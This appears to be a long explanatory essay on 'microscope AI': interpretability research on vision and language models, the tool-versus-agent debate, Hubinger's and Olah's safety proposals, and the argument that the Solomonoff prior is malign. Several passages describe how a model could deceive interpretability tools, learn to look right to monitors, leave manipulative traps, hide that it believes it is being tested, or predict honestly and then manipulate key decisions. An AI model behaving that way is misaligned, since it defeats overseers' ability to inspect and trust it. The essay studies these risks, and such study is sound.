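*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …)

where each *x* is the output of a neuron in the previous layer and each *w* is a weight. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites this one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.

A full curve detector gets most of its input from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in the previous layer. It receives the output of a crude detector for the same angle from 25 positions in the image, in a 5-by-5 grid, so 25 weights connect the two. When Olah and colleagues laid these weights out as a grid, the large positive ones formed a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The full detector therefore fires when the crude one detects suitable bits of curve at successive points along an arc. Crude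 detectors for the opposite angle inhibit it at each of those points. Full detectors for other angles have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors in sensible ways, for example to detect circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of how it works. The handmade version behaved much like the original. This is reverse compilation on a very small scale, and strong evidence that they had understood the main mechanism. It still falls short of Goh's standard, because the copy didn't match the original exactly and they didn't know what many of the smaller weights were for. They also couldn't rule out that something else occasionally makes these neurons fire.

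People learn little about the world from a curve detector because they already know about curves. But the same network also had a family of neurons that the researchers hadn't expected and found confusing at first. These neurons fire when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They seem to help the network find the edges of objects, especially when the background is out of focus. The researchers suggested that this discovery was perhaps a small success for the hope that models can teach people better abstractions.

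Olah and colleagues found both families of features in four networks with different designs, and also in models trained on photographs of places instead of the usual collection of objects and animals. Universality matters for microscope AI because a feature that appears across different designs and training photographs is less likely to be a quirk of one network. But they called their evidence anecdotal, and it covered only a couple of simple features.

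### Cats, cars and dogs

*Zoom In* also described polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as a serious problem because they make circuits very hard to read. One neuron in InceptionV1 fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 different connections.

The researchers' explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. In their example, one neuron detected cars, and in the next layer the network seemed to spread the car feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs.

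A small example shows how a network could get away with this. Suppose a layer has room for only two numbers but has to store three features: dog, car and flower. It can give them three directions, spaced evenly around a circle:

dog = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), flower = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the stored numbers by the feature's direction, pair by pair, and adds up the results. If the image contains only a car, the layer stores (−0.5, 0.87), and the readings are about −0.5 for dog, 1 for car and −0.5 for flower. Setting negative readings to zero leaves only the car. If a dog and a car appear together, the layer stores (0.5, 0.87), and dog and car each read only about 0.5. So this method works well as long as the features rarely appear together. It works much better when the layer stores more numbers, because the count of nearly perpendicular directions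 grows exponentially with how many it stores.

Superposition is only one possible reason for polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes others. For instance, a network might have no more features than neurons but store them along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

If superposition is the reason, researchers need a way to separate the mixed features, and the most common one is to use sparse autoencoders. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the early layers that Olah's team had studied. The autoencoders revealed more curve detectors, which filled gaps in the family, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to understand.

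Anthropic used related methods on Claude in its 2025 circuit-tracing work, which included the rhyming couplet example. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude first activated features for Dallas being in Texas, then features for Austin being its capital. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This experiment applied the kind of test *Zoom In* had called for to a language model.

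Other researchers doubt how much these methods find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues warn that interpretability has the same problem, since sparse autoencoders and several other methods can give plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random.

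This is a particular problem for microscope AI, because a random network hasn't learned anything. A feature that also appears before training may reflect the input or the autoencoder, and it can't count as knowledge the model has gained. An obvious precaution is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model and set aside any features that appear in both.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

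In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, rejected part of its argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks that he and Olah misread their main evidence for superposition. The theory requires a later neuron to recover the car feature from the dog neurons, but none does, and he knows of no other published circuit of that kind. *Zoom In* also stated that the neuron for cats and cars wasn't responding to anything the two had in common, but he now believes that it responds to a V shape found in both, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports.

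Cammarata blames the mess in InceptionV1's later layers on flaws in its design, and says weak interpretability tools made the mess look worse. He retrained the network with improvements that engineers had since developed for other reasons, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable.

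If Cammarata is right, the middle of Olah's curve needs a different explanation. Olah thought that small models had confused concepts because they lacked capacity. Cammarata's small models instead had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a bigger model had a neuron for each kind. On this account, AlexNet might have been harder to read than InceptionV1 because of how engineers designed it. That would be good for microscope AI, because people could choose designs that make models easier to read. It would also slightly weaken the comparison with natural objects, because biologists can't redesign the animals they study.

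Language models also look better than expected to him. In an early audit of one, Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons had one main job and about 2–4% remained unexplained. He thinks many neurons that seem to do unrelated things started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron started with the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

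These percentages depend on judgment, as Cammarata says. They change with how weak a response the researcher counts and with what counts as one job. A story that connects "iy" to "do it yourself" is convincing when someone has watched the neuron change during training, but people are good at inventing such stories afterwards. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since someone can know the main job of nearly every neuron and still have little idea how millions of them together write a proof.

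Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. Language models pass a list of numbers from layer to layer, and the neurons in each layer read from it and add to it. Linsefors expects something like superposition in this list, where space is limited, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

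Goodfire, where Cammarata works, has also published results relevant to Goh's old standard. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the researchers removed 92% of neuron activations, starting with the weakest, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So most of the activity a person would have to explain hardly affects the model's predictions. But Goh wanted no loss of accuracy at all, and removing the weak activations doesn't explain the strong ones that remain.

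### Knowledge without the whole mechanism

Anthropic, where Olah continued this line of work, has moved away from the most ambitious version of it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking the network into readable components and describing how they interact. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

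Lindsey is more encouraging about turning a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the language model they are studying. The first copy receives a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers:

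numbers → text → reconstructed numbers

Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original, so the text has to contain information about the original. Training doesn't reward the text for being true or even readable, yet the descriptions became more informative as it went on, and they came to include details such as a user's occupation when the model could infer them from context. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. Anthropic now builds monitors on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

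Reading out knowledge requires much less than Olah's reverse compilation. Goodfire's researchers never explained how Pleiades works as a whole, and they didn't need to before testing fragment length on other patients. Even if they had misunderstood some of the features, they would have learned from the test whether the idea was right. People who only want knowledge can ignore the parts of a network they don't understand, losing only what those parts contain.

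Turning activity into text doesn't give them this knowledge directly, though, because each description covers only what the model represents at one moment in processing one input. A linguist studying Google Translate would want a rule that holds across millions of sentences, and would have to work it out from many descriptions. Because a language model writes the descriptions, some may include plausible details that the activity doesn't contain. The method may also do worst on the alien concepts at the far end of Olah's curve, since nobody has words for them yet.

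The check for optimization in Hubinger's first step is much more demanding, because people have to know about the whole model, including the parts they can't read. A model's builders could have thousands of true findings about blood or grammar and still not be able to pass that step.

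## How did the idea become a safety proposal?

When Hubinger presented microscope AI to safety researchers in November 2019, they had been arguing for seven years about whether a very capable AI system would have to act on its own. Unlike the best-known alternatives to agents, Olah's idea didn't rely on a system's outputs.

### Tools, agents and services

Much of the argument goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, didn't recommend donating to the institute. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a superintelligent AI to pursue goals and wanted to work out how to give it good ones. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if experts had checked the goals carefully, and he thought the institute had neglected a safer option.

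Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but only displays them. He described both agents and tools as programs that first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given their data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to a person along with its likely consequences. As long as programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and that this would be "far more safe".

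In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern gave two reasons to expect agents to win anyway. One is that people are slow. Suppose a person takes up a share *h* of the time needed for each decision and the AI takes up the rest. Making the AI *s* times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

which can never exceed 1/*h*. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast AI can only double its speed. A competitor who removes the overseer has no such limit.

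Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, began by predicting the moves in human games. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that never came up in those games.

The argument about speed applies even more to microscope AI than to tools. Someone using Google Maps only has to approve a route, whereas someone using microscope AI has to study the road network and plan the route, so *h* is close to 1. The argument about learning is weaker than it looks, because Gwern counts many things as actions, including attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of a network's input more weight than others. A pure predictor can have attention too, but it can't run an experiment to get data that nobody has collected.

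In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that general-purpose agents would add little value. AI companies mostly sell services, such as translation or image recognition. Drexler expected these services to multiply until together they could do almost anything people wanted, including developing new services. Agents would be just one kind of product. His example of a safe service was translation. A translator takes in text, outputs text and stops. It might know a lot about psychology and chemistry, but an efficient system would use that knowledge only to translate. Olah also used translation as his example, but he wanted to access the knowledge itself.

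### Hubinger's account of Olah's views

Hubinger wrote *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* after many conversations with Olah, who then led OpenAI's Clarity team, a group that studied the insides of neural networks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of what people can.) Olah had published very little about how he thought interpretability would make AI safer. Hubinger warned readers that everything in the post was his interpretation, and Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

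Olah was less comfortable with the credit, and wrote that anything new in the post came more from a loose community around Distill than from him. He named Carter, Nielsen and Cammarata, and pointed out that not everyone in that community shared his views on safety. So the post is evidence of Olah's own views, not those of interpretability researchers in general.

The post covers four ways interpretability could help with safety, in Olah's order of importance. Microscope AI comes last.

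Auditing comes first. Before deploying a model, its developers can examine it with every tool they have, and if they find it has learned something dangerous, they can discard it and train another. Olah called this a "mulligan", a golf term for replaying a bad shot. His team was practicing with an auditing game in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher has to find the change by examining the network's insides, without looking at the pictures it gets wrong. Olah hoped that people who could do this reliably would also catch real problems. Hubinger added that auditing might fail if the model was trying to deceive the tools.

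If researchers knew why their models worked, they could also improve the designs deliberately and foresee how the models might fail. Olah expected attitudes to change too. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about when the bridges get bigger. Once they have seen an engineer calculate the loads on a bridge, they will notice when nobody has done so.

Deliberate design could also speed up AI development, which safety researchers often want to avoid. Olah accepted this but thought the benefits would outweigh it. He also thought the speedup wasn't a danger yet, because understanding a model was still a poor way to improve it. His team had found that the neurons for three-dimensional curvature in InceptionV1 all form in one place, and concluded that adding neurons there might help. Someone else got much better results by adding layers at random and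 trying a dozen other changes.

The third use is feedback on process. Training normally scores only a model's answers. With good enough tools, it could also score how the model reached them, much as teachers ask students to show their work:

total loss = loss on the answers + *λ* × penalty for bad reasoning

where *λ* sets how much the reasoning counts. Olah and his coauthors had already warned that a model trained this way might learn to look right to the tools without being right. This is a particular problem for microscope AI, because people would be reading the model with the same tools that training had taught it to satisfy. A team that wanted a microscope would probably have to give up this third use, or at least keep one set of tools out of training.

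### "Microscopes not agents"

Olah began his argument for the fourth use by complaining that most safety researchers seemed to have accepted that somebody had to build agents, even though they talked a lot about avoiding a race in which developers cut corners. Hubinger mentions Drexler as a notable exception. Olah mostly agreed with Gwern that agents would be more competitive by default, but he didn't think building them was inevitable. He thought agents were the default because many of the people thinking about AGI saw them as the shortest path to it.

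Olah also conceded that microscopes would probably not be competitive, so he was mostly relying on his other three uses. He still kept the idea, partly because he hoped the machine-learning field might still turn towards understanding its models.

The other reason applies even if the field doesn't change. Suppose interpretability tools become very good, and the largest coalition of AI developers has a strong lead over the next largest. That coalition might then be able to stick with microscopes "for quite some time". It could use that time to work out how to align agents, or to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that no rival could stop it.

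Microscope AI then has much less to achieve, because it only has to be useful until the coalition's lead runs out and no longer has to beat agents in an open market. But the lead has to last until the coalition learns how to build safe agents. If the coalition is two years ahead and needs three years to learn this, its rivals will build unsafe agents first. Nobody in the discussion tried to estimate either number. A coalition may also misjudge its lead, since its rivals can hide their progress.

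A decisive advantage also raises a worry about the people who would hold it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that an oracle AI would give its operators immense power, which might be illegitimate and which they might not use for the common good. The same is true of any microscope good enough to put one coalition permanently ahead, and checking the model for hidden goals wouldn't stop the people using it from misusing that power.

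### What would make a microscope safe?

Hubinger says little in his post about why a microscope would be safe, except that it doesn't act. Readers discussed this question in the comments on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* and gave several different answers.

The simplest reason to think a microscope AI would be safer is that it cannot act. It doesn't control a robot arm or a bank account, and it makes no suggestions for people to carry out. This prevents many ordinary accidents. Olah thought accidents were a much broader concern for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which try out actions and are trained to repeat the ones that earn a reward. A cleaning robot may learn to knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across a room. If a microscope AI learns something false about blood, it only gives people a bad idea, which they can test before anyone gets hurt.

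But people act on what they read. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that Google Maps doesn't drive any cars, yet so many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic it predicts. A microscope may even give people more information than an oracle does. A pseudonymous commenter, Gurkenglas, described the proposal as increasing the bandwidth from the model to people while decreasing the bandwidth from people to the model. An oracle might return one paragraph, whereas people using a microscope would search through everything the model computes.

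Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, once half-jokingly suggested an extreme form of isolation. People would bury the computer in an underground bunker and train the model under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. After training, they would cut the power, dig up the computer and inspect the model. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious misaligned system could have left manipulative booby traps on the hard drive. So cutting off a model's actions protects people well against a model that is merely mistaken, but much less well against one that is trying to influence the people inspecting it.

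Byrnes therefore argued that a microscope is safe for a different reason, which is that the model doesn't predict the downstream consequences of its outputs. This, he wrote, "automatically rules out manipulation and deceit". To manipulate someone on purpose, a system has to predict how they will react to an output and choose the output for that reason. Every agent needs this kind of prediction, and even a robot vacuum cleaner has to anticipate what its motors will do. Oracles and Drexler's translator can work without it. If Byrnes is right, the feature that makes a microscope safe would also make some tools safe.

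Byrnes's condition lets the model know how its outputs affect the world, but the model must never choose an output for those effects. Suppose a model forecasts share prices and its owners publish the forecasts. The model may well learn that published forecasts move prices, and an economist using the model as a microscope would want to know that. The danger starts when the model chooses a forecast because of how it will move the price. Hubinger replied that avoiding this was exactly what he wanted from "myopia", and he later defined a myopic model as one that determines its output by some fixed standard rather than by the output's consequences.

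If the condition held, it would deal with most of the worry about booby traps, but refusing to deploy a model doesn't make it hold. Byrnes thought meeting the condition would require a safe training procedure and an interface that people build separately, so that training never shapes what the readers see. He regarded both as open problems, though he was happy with interpretability tools as the interface. Training a model to predict data seemed "awfully safe" to him, but he wasn't sure that it was. Hubinger agreed that it seemed much safer than reinforcement learning and that some concerns remained.

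Byrnes also hoped that the interface would show what causes what, rather than only list features, and perhaps even search through chains of causes for a way to get a result people want. That would make a microscope far more useful, but also turn it back into Karnofsky's tool, which calculates the best action and displays it. People would at least have written the search themselves, but they would still have to decide whether to trust a plan they might not be able to check, and a summary of the plan can leave out its worst side effect.

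### Does a microscope have an incentive?

Gurkenglas gave a different reason for preferring microscopes to oracles. An oracle needs an incentive to answer usefully, whereas microscopes "cannot help but understand". If people train an oracle by rating its answers, training rewards whatever they like to hear, which may include flattery and false confidence. Nobody rates the inner layers of a microscope. Olah called this description "very eloquent" and wrote that it matched his own reasons.

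A commenter named Ofer objected that people have to train a microscope AI too. A model that predicts text gets a better score for better answers about which word comes next, so it also seems to have an incentive to give useful answers.

Ofer is right that there is an incentive, but it is to match the data. The predictor is scored against text that has already been written, so fooling a reader doesn't improve its score. What people read in a microscope is a by-product of that training. This is an advantage, but a team could easily lose it. Adding a penalty for bad reasoning to the loss would bring the readers' opinions into training. So would training twenty models and keeping the one whose insides looked most reassuring, even if each had learned only from data.

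Gurkenglas also made the bolder claim that a microscope is useful even if it isn't aligned. Almost any goal is easier to reach with an accurate model of the world, so even a system with bad goals would build one, and people could read that model. To keep such a system from attacking its readers, Gurkenglas proposed telling it almost nothing about the world. It might learn only to play Nomic, a game in which changing the rules is a move. It wouldn't know enough about people to aim an attack at them, but they could still study it to learn how to design AI.

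Byrnes replied that this might be safer but would be "dramatically less useful", because a system that knows only Nomic can't explain what causes Alzheimer's. Such a system might also learn a lot about the outside world by observing its own algorithm.

The two of them had described a trade-off that applies to any microscope. The knowledge that makes a model worth reading can also help it mislead the reader. This trade-off is much milder for some subjects than for others. Pleiades learned enough about DNA to lead researchers to fragment length, and DNA probably contains very little about how to manipulate a doctor. A model trained on most of the internet would contain far more knowledge that people want, but also far more information about people that could help it mislead them.

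### Training or use?

Ofer's main point was that, as he understood it, a microscope differs from other models only in what people do with it after training. If so, the protection begins only when training ends, and doesn't make a model any less dangerous during training. He concluded that people should use only safe training procedures to make microscopes, and shouldn't train arbitrarily capable models in the belief that they would be harmless until someone used them.

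Leaving a model unused has a drawback. A badly trained agent tends to cause visible problems while it is still weak, and its developers can learn from them. Developers who only look inside their models may get no such warning until they have trained a very capable one.

Under Ofer's definition, a microscope is just a model that people inspect instead of using. Other readers noticed that people could therefore train an agent, disconnect it from anything it might act on, and read what it had learned. Olah evidently thought that how a model was trained mattered too, since he considered agents riskier. But an agent may be the better choice for some subjects. Gwern's argument about learning suggests this, because the best Go programs have learned things that no collection of human games contains.

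Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, used Go to test the proposal when he reviewed the post about a year later. By then, Go players had free programs stronger than AlphaGo, and these had changed how people thought about the game. But players had learned from the programs' outputs, such as which corner moves they played and how they estimated each side's chances. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside a program. Researchers didn't even know whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go where this would have been easy to check. Filan couldn't tell whether the method had failed or hardly anyone had tried it.

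This criticism was fair at the time. The later chess project with AlphaZero partly answers it, because the knowledge in that project did come from the program's internals, even though AlphaZero would fail Hubinger's check.

The safety comes partly from how the model is trained and partly from how it is used. Keeping a model out of use stops its outputs from doing harm, however it was trained. Training it only to predict makes it less likely to contain goals that concern the people studying it. For AlphaZero, keeping it out of use is enough, because its goal is to win a board game. That wouldn't be enough for an agent trained to negotiate. Such an agent would have had long practice at predicting and changing what people believe, and what it learned could influence the people studying it. A microscope that knows a lot about human beings therefore needs both protections.

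### What the 2020 paper added

Hubinger's 2019 post presents microscope AI as a hope of Olah's. In his overview of eleven proposals, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Hubinger turned it into a procedure that people could compare with others. Besides outer and inner alignment, his four criteria include two kinds of competitiveness, which nobody had separated before:

- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead afford to train the system this way without throwing the lead away?
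- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the things people want advanced AI for?

He explained why safety alone wasn't enough by comparing the proposals with doing nothing. Doing nothing can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't stop other people from causing one. A good proposal has to reduce the danger overall, for example by being powerful enough to help with alignment research. Olah's leading coalition fits this framework well, because the training criterion is whether a lead would survive.

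The most important change to microscope AI was the check for optimization. Auditing and microscopes were separate items on Olah's 2019 list. The 2020 version combines them, so that people audit the model during training as well as at the end, before they rely on what they read in it. Hubinger explains why the audits should happen during training when he discusses another proposal, which trains an agent and inspects it afterwards. He thought such an inspection could plausibly catch a model that had simply learned the wrong goal, but probably not a deceptive one, because it is very hard to make tools that work on a model that is trying to trick them. People would probably have to build the checks into training to keep deception from developing at all.

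This partly answers Ofer, since people are now watching during the period he was worried about. It also offers a way to test for something close to Byrnes's condition instead of assuming it, because a model that performs no optimization can't be choosing its outputs for their effects. But it's unclear whether anyone could carry out the check, and Hubinger was unsure that optimization and prediction can be told apart even in theory.

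Hubinger was somewhat more hopeful about competitiveness than Olah had been. He thought people could train powerful predictors competitively, given the success of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but he didn't know how expensive it would be to extract what they had learned. He called performance "perhaps the biggest question mark". Microscope AI is unlikely to help with fine motor control, or with small decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them would cost too much. It has a good chance of being competitive where people make a few very important decisions, as chief executives and AI researchers do, because a human decision-maker then adds little to the cost and may even be an advantage in negotiations. It could also give people the knowledge to build other systems safely for the remaining tasks. So Gwern's speed limit matters a great deal in share trading, but hardly at all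 for a decision that a company makes once a year. AI research is a doubtful example because it involves a few big choices of direction but also thousands of small experiments, which a microscope does nothing to speed up.

### Avoiding people instead of agents

Right after microscope AI, Hubinger discusses a proposal he calls STEM AI and describes as similar. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to make sure it doesn't reason about anything else. The goal is to avoid modeling human beings, whereas microscope AI is meant to avoid agents. A model that hasn't learned about people should be much worse at tricking them. It may also be less likely to become an agent, because modeling agents such as people could make a model more like one.

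STEM AI avoids some of the limits of microscope AI because people would use it for its answers. Nobody has to understand how the model designed a protein, as long as the protein works when a laboratory makes it. Hubinger thought that solving scientific problems alone could bring enormous economic benefits and cure major diseases. But restricting the model to science isn't quite enough to make it safe, because while solving a problem it might create a second model that does reason about the outside world. Hubinger proposed either preventing all optimization, as in microscope AI, or making sure that any optimization was myopic.

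STEM AI is also the only one of the eleven proposals that can't help with aligning AI, because that work involves thinking about what people want, and STEM AI's safety depends on never doing so. It might even make matters worse if its discoveries made advanced AI easier to build but no easier to align. A microscope could help with alignment, since people can train it on data about human beings or other AI systems, but those are also the subjects it could best mislead them about.

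Developers could combine the two ideas. A model that has learned only about DNA, and that people only inspect, would neither act in the world nor model human minds. This might be the safest kind of microscope to build first, but it wouldn't help a leading coalition learn how to align agents before its time ran out.

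## Is prediction a safe thing to train for?

Hubinger concluded in his overview that microscope AI is probably not outer aligned, because a perfect predictor might be manipulative. This is surprising because predicting data looks about as harmless as a training objective can be. A model improves its score only by matching the data, and influencing people would not seem to help it do that.

Hubinger judges an objective by the models that do best on it. If *L*(*M*) is the loss of a model *M*, and *L*\* is the lowest loss any model can reach, the condition for outer alignment is:

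if *L*(*M*) = *L*\*, then *M* is trying to do what people want

No real model will reach *L*\*. Hubinger still considers models that would, because developers keep lowering the loss as their methods improve. If an objective is slightly wrong, a weak model may never get good enough at it for anyone to notice the flaw, but a stronger one will. If the best-scoring models are all safe, progress at least leads toward safe models, although a model that falls short of *L*\* can still go wrong.

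The definition of outer alignment fits predictors awkwardly, because a predictor such as a weather model doesn't need to try to do anything. For microscope AI, the useful question is whether a perfect predictor would ever choose a prediction for its effect on people, which Byrnes hoped a microscope would never do. The definition also has a gap that matters more for a microscope than for most systems. The loss depends only on a model's predictions, so two models can both score perfectly while one of them also does something harmful internally. Under a strict reading of the definition, no objective that scores only outputs is outer aligned. But Hubinger had a more specific problem in mind, in which the predictions themselves go wrong.

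### A weight for every program

Suppose a predictor has been given the digits 0101. One program prints 01 over and over, and another prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. Both fit the data, but the first prints 0 next and the second prints 1. Another digit will rule out one of them, but infinitely many other programs will still fit the digits so far and print different digits later. So a predictor needs a prior, which is a rule for how much weight each program gets before any data arrive.

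In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a rule that favors short programs. A program that is *ℓ* bits long gets a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so every extra bit halves its weight. This is the universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for a string of digits *x*:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*p*)), summed over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*

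The probability that the next digit is 1 is then *M*(*x* followed by 1) divided by *M*(*x*). This prediction combines all the programs that fit the past digits, giving more weight to shorter ones.

Theorists use this prior as a model of perfect prediction because, given enough data, no computable method can do much better at predicting any sequence that a program could generate. How long a program runs does not affect its weight in the prior, so a short program that needs a trillion years to print its first digit gets more weight than a slightly longer one that finishes in a second.

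### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior is "malign". Mark Xu set out the argument in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). It goes roughly like this:

1. The prior includes every program, so it includes programs that simulate whole universes. These can be very short, because a universe may need only a few simple laws and a simple starting state.
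2. Some of these universes run long enough for intelligent beings to evolve and gradually take control of their surroundings.
3. Some of these beings work out that their universe is a short program, so whatever happens in it affects the prior. If people somewhere else use the prior to make important decisions, the beings can influence those decisions.
4. The beings study the people who might use the prior and predict the data those people will see. They then write their predictions wherever a simple program would be likely to read its output, such as one particular cell in a grid.
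5. Accurate predictions keep their program in the running while other programs drop out. When an important decision comes up, the beings change the prediction to get the result they want.

Xu used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few fixed rules, to estimate how short such a program could be. He allowed about 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for where to read the output. That makes 16 bytes, though he thought anything from 10 to 1,000 was reasonable. The estimate is a guess, because nobody knows whether 8 bytes are enough for such a pattern.

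Xu uses a joke programming language to illustrate how the best way to predict a person's typing could involve another universe. Programmers in this language have to type every character ten times, but one command runs ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any long program is to use that command and write the rest in Python. Any safety feature of the joke language would be useless, because nearly all the shortest programs would bypass it.

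An honest program has to describe our universe and then pick out one keyboard in it, which may take a great many bits. The simulated beings avoid some of these bits by considering only places where someone is using the prior for something important. Xu guessed that they could gain a factor of a million to a billion by concentrating on people whose version of the prior favors the beings' own universe, and another factor of a thousand by concentrating on important decisions. Together these advantages would amount to about 30 to 40 bits.

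Even a much smaller advantage would be enough. Suppose an honest program of 1,000 bits and a manipulative one of 990 bits both fit all the past data. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2⁻⁹⁹⁰, so the manipulative program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the honest one. If the honest program now gives some event a 1% chance and the manipulative one gives it 99%, the combined forecast is about 98.9%. No earlier test could have revealed the difference, because the two programs had made the same predictions until then.

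### Slow programs

The manipulative program has to simulate a universe until life evolves, then wait while the inhabitants study other universes. Anyone who wants a forecast this week would have to ignore it. One way to build that into the prior is to charge for time as well as length, which is the idea behind the "speed prior":

weight = 2^(−(*ℓ* + log₂ *t*))

where *t* is the number of steps the program takes. Each doubling of the running time now costs one bit. If the manipulative program takes 2³⁰ times as long as the honest one, it pays 30 bits for its slowness and keeps its 10-bit advantage in length. The honest program wins by 2²⁰, or about a million to one, and the combined forecast goes back to 1%.

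All real predictors face limits of this kind. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that nobody can compute the universal prior, so no scientist or AI system could use it, although computable approximations exist. Hubinger gave the same reason for not rejecting microscope AI. He wrote that the argument depends on an uncomputable limit, and that approximations could be "completely fine" if their computing time grew only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. A neural network does too little arithmetic for each word it predicts to simulate the history of a universe.

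Penalizing slow programs may not remove the problem altogether, because life might evolve quickly in some simple universes. Xu also reports Hubinger's argument that even a fast program can waste time. If the program searches for a second program to make the predictions, a longer search might find a faster one, but the search takes time too. It can therefore be quicker overall to accept a second program that spends some of its steps on something else, such as trying to influence people.

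The prior also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. A program that takes 990 bits in one language may take 1,020 in another, which would reverse the result of the example. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that different versions of the prior agree more and more as data accumulate, but this doesn't help much with a program that behaves perfectly until an important moment. Xu suggested choosing the language at random, for example from very detailed historical records. The simulated beings would then struggle to predict which version of the prior people were using, and might decide that trying wasn't worth the effort.

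### Would anyone inside bother?

The debate has continued for a decade. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Malign Prior Arguments*, has ten entries from 2018 to 2025. One is called "Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign", and another is called "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal."

An obvious objection is that bad intentions take extra bits to describe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes building AI as a predictor with no goals, points out that adding just 10 bits of instructions for an agent cuts a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024, and that elaborate plans would need many more bits. The added instructions would probably also make the theory's predictions worse, which would reduce its weight further.

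Xu had already answered a version of this. In Christiano's argument, the program contains only the laws of a universe. The beings who evolve there come up with the plan to predict honestly and then cheat, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length. This answer is good if the prior covers every possible program, but it is less convincing against the 2025 proposal, whose model consists of many variables that each have only a few direct causes. An agent would have to fit somewhere in that structure, and would probably make the model larger.

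nostalgebraist (2024) raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The simulated beings live inside a computer program, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. They can influence it, but they don't understand it well enough to steer it. They could understand a practical substitute and simulate people who use it, but a practical substitute would favor fast programs, and their universe is a slow one, so they couldn't influence the substitute.

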